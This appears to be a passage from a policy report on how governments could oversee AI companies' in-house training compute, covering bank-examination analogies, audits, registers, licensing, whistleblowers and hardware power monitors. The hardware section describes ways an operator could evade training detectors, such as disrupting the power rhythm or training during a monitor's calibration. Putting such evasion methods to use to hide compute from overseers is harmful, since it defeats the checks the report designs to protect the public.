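Under the Federal Reserve Act, a bank's loans to any one affiliate, such as a sister company with the same parent, may not exceed 10% of the bank's capital. The bank must take collateral and may not offer better terms than it would give a stranger. Under a separate rule, insiders (directors, executives and large shareholders) cannot borrow on easier terms than other customers, and the rest of the board must approve a large loan to one of them. Examiners inspect most banks every 12 to 18 months, and the largest banks have permanent examination teams.

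Suppose Northgate, the cloud company in the earlier example, were a bank with $15 billion in capital, and its sister company Larkfield asked for $2 billion. Northgate could lend Larkfield at most $1.5 billion, and an examiner could check the file to see whether the terms were fair. The table applies the same rules to Larkfield's request for 40,000 H100s.

| Rule for a bank | Counterpart for a cloud company with its own laboratory |
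|---|---|
| An affiliate borrows on the same terms as a stranger | The laboratory files the same request and statement of purpose as an outside renter |
| The rest of the board approves a large loan to an insider | Executives who do not run the laboratory approve any training run above a threshold |
| Loans to one affiliate stay below 10% of capital | No useful counterpart |
| Examiners read the loan files | Inspectors read the logs that show which chips worked on which job |

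The measure in the last row would make the biggest difference. In the in-house version of the Larkfield story, nobody outside Northgate knew that all 40,000 chips were training one model, but an inspector who read the scheduling logs would have seen it.

The comparison between banks and AI companies holds because both need accurate internal records to operate, and both have reasons to judge themselves leniently. An outsider with the right to read those records can therefore learn a great deal.

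The comparison with banking fails in several other ways. The 10% limit protects a bank's depositors if an affiliate cannot repay. A cloud company that gives half its chips to its own laboratory puts no depositors at risk, and the danger from a powerful model doesn't depend on what share of the company's chips trained it. The limits on affiliates also apply to separate legal companies, while Microsoft's laboratory is part of Microsoft. Even in banking, only examiners would see what an internal department like this does.

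Money transfers also leave records at other banks, whereas a training run may leave none outside the company. A yearly inspection would usually come after a 38-day run like MAI-Base-2's had ended.

Examiners don't always act on what they find. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, concluded that its supervisors had seen weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

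### Auditors and inspectors

Several current proposals would send outsiders into AI companies, mostly to audit whether a developer manages risk properly, for example by following its own safety framework. An inspection of allocation records would instead check how the company used its chips, so it could uncover a large unreported training run.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is mainly about audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored it with two more members from each party, and the House sent it to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). A developer would need a yearly independent audit if it had used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A developer above $5 billion in revenue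 and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed verification organization, which would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months.

Both the auditors and the verification organizations could have access to whatever records, staff and systems were "reasonably necessary" for their work, which might include Google's scheduling logs. But Google's framework does not require anyone to approve a training run before it starts, so an auditor checking only whether Google had followed the framework would have little reason to ask for the logs.

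The developer would choose and pay these outsiders, as the industrial plants in India did with their pollution auditors. The bill partly addresses this conflict of interest by requiring the department to revoke a verification organization's license if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the organization had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix.

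The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations is a more serious weakness. The department could raise it but not lower it, even as training becomes more efficient. Like SB 53, the bill may not apply to Microsoft, however much the company spends on AI.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government a more direct role by placing its evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external use, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could also make companies set and obey limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)) and a full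 draft about two weeks later.

Compute is presumably such an input. If CAISI limited it, evaluators would need a company's scheduling logs to check compliance, regardless of who owned the chips. The SAFE AI Act is therefore the current bill most likely to lead to real inspection of in-house training. But most of its provisions would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

The White House is moving faster on audits. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. In September, ARI (2026) published a coalition letter to the Senate, which argued that companies control how much they disclose when transparency is voluntary, and that audits should be mandatory and independent.

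Placing evaluators in every company would not cost much by industry standards. A hundred evaluators paid $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year, or about 15% of what a training run like MAI-Base-2's might cost. It would be harder to find a hundred people who can interpret training logs and don't already work for a developer.

Companies may object more strongly to giving outsiders continuous access to their secrets. A government could instead inspect them at random. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that neither Biden's executive order nor the EU's AI Act had a robust system for such spot checks.

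A few random checks are unlikely to find a modest run in a huge fleet, though. Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, enough for 86 clusters like the one that trained MAI-Base-2. If inspectors made 50 checks a year, each covering one such cluster for one week, they would have about a 6% chance of finding a hidden run of that size. For a run of 10^27 operations on ten times as many chips, the chance would be about 75%. Random checks would work better if the company first had to list all its runs. Inspectors could then compare what they found with the list, and any unlisted run would be a violation.

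### Registering large clusters

The government could again require companies to report the location and computing power of their large clusters, as Biden's executive order did, whether or not the clusters serve customers. This would cost little because few companies have such clusters. It would need a new law or another executive order based on the Defense Production Act.

No pending federal bill appears to bring in-house training back under oversight. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register, but they would only have to give their names, offices, owners and contacts. The penalty for failing to register would be $10,000 a day, which is trivial for a company that may spend $5 million a day on a single training run.

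The closest proposal is an environmental bill. Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer want AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Fifty megawatts can power very roughly 50,000 H100s. At 34% utilization, they could perform 10^26 operations in about ten weeks, so the bill would cover any single site capable of a very large run. The agency would learn about each site's environmental impact but probably not about its chips.

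Registering data centers is one of the hardest measures to evade because the buildings are hard to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centers by their heat. An owner could still understate the number of chips inside.

The main drawback of a capacity register is that it would reveal little about how the capacity is used. It would still help with other checks, because inspectors can't tell whether a list of training runs is complete if they don't know how many clusters the company has. It would also identify a new company that builds its own data center, as xAI did, and so never appears in a cloud company's records.

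A published register could help spies and saboteurs choose targets, so the government would have to keep the details confidential.

### Licensing compute providers

As Microsoft proposed in 2023, a government could require a license for every large AI data center, including those that developers build for themselves. The license could require an operator to keep records, admit inspectors and give notice before a large training run. Of the seven measures, only this one could stop a run before it starts.

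The United States has not tried overseeing in-house training, though California came close with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. A 2024 bill in Congress, S. 5616, would have created a single office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and infrastructure as a service. The office could have compared what developers, chip sellers and cloud companies reported to it.

Egan and Heim report that in 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection, wanted the US to supply its most advanced chips only to buyers who agreed to minimum standards. This rule would cover the Nvidia chips that Suleyman's laboratory at Microsoft now uses to train its models. It would not cover Google's TPUs unless it also applied to chips that a company designs for itself.

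Licensing would be the most burdensome option, because every developer would have to wait for approval, and a large company could bear the delay more easily than a start-up. A license would also be hard to revoke. If the government revoked the license for one of Google's data centers, hospitals and banks could lose the software they run there. A regulator would be more likely to act if the license covered only the cluster used for training, because suspending it would not affect cloud customers.

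The blocking powers in current bills mostly apply to developers. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, 2026 (Targeted News Service), would license models and require developers to get approval before releasing them, by which time an in-house training run would be over.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the government intervene earlier. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. The power would work equally well for Google and for a developer that rents computing capacity, but only if the Secretary knew about the training run in time.

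Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed a bill requiring companies to be able to shut down their models. Lieu's office presents it as a response to deployed models that go rogue or lack safeguards, so it would do little about training.

### Protecting employees who report violations

An employee can tell the government that a report is false or omits a training run. The other measures are unlikely to produce such direct information, and protecting employees who do so costs very little. California's SB 53 already protects some employees.

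Federal whistleblower protection is uncertain. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft of the Great American AI Act that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 included whistleblower protections. The official summary of their FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, does not mention any. That bill would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident in confidence, but an engineer who did so might still lose her job.

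Many employees want more oversight. The Office of Rep. Whitesides cites a July statement in which more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies asked the government to help develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Some of the companies' chief executives also signed, and signing alongside them is much easier than reporting one's employer alone.

A government cannot rely on whistleblowers coming forward, but it can make this more likely by paying them. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. The same reward would achieve little under SB 53, because 10% of the maximum fine is $100,000, and an engineer may have far more than that in company shares. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, 10% of the largest possible fine on Microsoft would be about $1.1 billion.

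A disgruntled employee could also make a false accusation. The agency would need a way to check it, and the scheduling logs would usually show whether it was true.

### Measuring the work from outside the chips

The measures described so far all rely on records or people inside the company. Researchers are also trying to detect training from its physical effects. The chips in a training run alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls rhythmically.

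Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that tracks the rhythm of training in a datacentre's power use, even when that rhythm drifts. They tested it on simulated power data from a site whose operator claimed to be running only finished models. With two meter readings a second and a false alarm rate of 1%, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no effort to hide. Its detection rate was within 4 percentage points of the best possible.

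They then tried eight ways of hiding a run. The only one that worked was varying the amount of work in each step enough to break up the rhythm. In its strongest form, this hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, this technique also required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

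These results are promising for a cheap meter, but they come from simulations that included only training and running AI models. A real site may also do other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modeling. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, power data alone cannot distinguish such work from AI training.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a monitor that measures the current flowing into the chips. The monitor is calibrated on a recording of permitted work and raises an alarm when the current doesn't match. It caught all 188 attempts to run training between periods of permitted work, with a typical delay of three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One false alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but at that pace each monitor would raise almost three a day, which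 could overwhelm inspectors at a large site.

The monitor learns what is normal from the recording, so if the operator secretly trains a model while making it, the monitor will treat training as normal. It may then raise no alarm when the operator trains models later. At a rented cluster, the cloud company could make the recording before the customer moves in. With in-house training, the company that might cheat also controls the machines, so an inspector would have to be present during the recording.

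A third method checks the jobs a company declares against its data center's traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that a verifier store a time-stamped hash of all traffic between the data center and the outside world. The company would later have to show that its declared jobs match that traffic. The two sides would not need a chip that both trust, which is useful if the company designs its own chips. The company would need to be able to reproduce its jobs exactly. Microsoft's training system can do this, but repeating even one day of a run like MAI-Base-2's might cost about $5 million.

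No government uses these methods for AI yet, and officials would need a legal right to install the equipment.

The power and current monitors are also poorly suited to overseeing in-house training. An alarm that detects training is useful at a site where training is banned, but Google is allowed to train models and does so every day. A regulator needs to know how large each run is, which the monitors were not built to measure.

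Meters could still reduce the number of clusters whose logs inspectors have to read. Google could declare which clusters it uses for training and which only serve users. Inspectors would read the logs of the training clusters and use meters to check the others. If DeepMind's share of Google's compute were all in declared training clusters, meters alone could cover more than half of the fleet.

### What Congress might pass

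None of these bills is likely to become law in its present form very soon. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That helps the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors are mostly Democrats. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto them.

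Lawmakers' views on overriding state AI laws have changed quickly. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that a Senate draft would have overridden these laws in exchange for a federal duty of care and a power to block models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have stopped states from imposing new transparency and audit duties of this kind. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has so far not formally sponsored the new version. Hashim and colleagues report that neither the revised bill nor the other two would override stronger state laws. A federal law might therefore add to the duties in California, New York and Illinois instead of replacing them.

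### Rented and in-house training under each measure

| Measure | What the overseer would learn | Who could falsify it | Legal authority in the US | Cost | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal teams as customers | Chips, dates and purpose of each project | The company | New law | Low | No |
| Cluster registration | Who has how much capacity, and where | The operator, but buildings are hard to hide | New law, or an order under the Defense Production Act | Low | Yes, in the US until January 2025 |
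| Independent audits | Whether the developer manages risk as it promised | The company or a lenient auditor | Exists in Illinois; new federal law elsewhere | Medium | From 2028 in Illinois |
| Inspection of allocation records | Which runs took place and how large they were | The company, if it alters logs that many employees use | New law | Medium | In banking, but apparently not for AI training |
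| Protected whistleblowing | That a report is false or missing | A dishonest employee | Exists in California; new federal law elsewhere | Low | Yes, in California |
| Licensing of providers | Whatever the license requires | The company | New law | High | No |
| Hardware measurement | Whether machines are training a model | The company, if it controls the meters or the recording | New law | Low for meters, higher for inspectors | No |

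Registration, licensing and hardware measurement apply to the computing cluster itself, so they work the same way whether its operator rents it out or uses it. Inspectors can also examine allocation records in both cases. When a developer rents, they have to visit two companies but can compare what they find at each. In-house training keeps all the records at one company, so inspectors can check them only against physical evidence and what employees tell them.

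Requiring cloud companies to treat their internal teams as customers would add much less. If Google already had to report its training compute as a developer, a second report from Google Cloud would contain the same number from the same scheduling system. A report from Amazon on Anthropic's runs, by contrast, would give the government a separate source. Independent audits and the federal bills' rules on releasing models apply to developers, so they cover Google and Anthropic equally, but they don't replace the separate source that is missing when Google trains in-house.

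Some of the cheaper measures depend on others. Inspectors need a register to know where to put their meters, and an engineer can report a run as missing only if the law requires the company to list it. A register and a duty to list large runs would therefore have to come first, and Congress could create both without introducing licensing.
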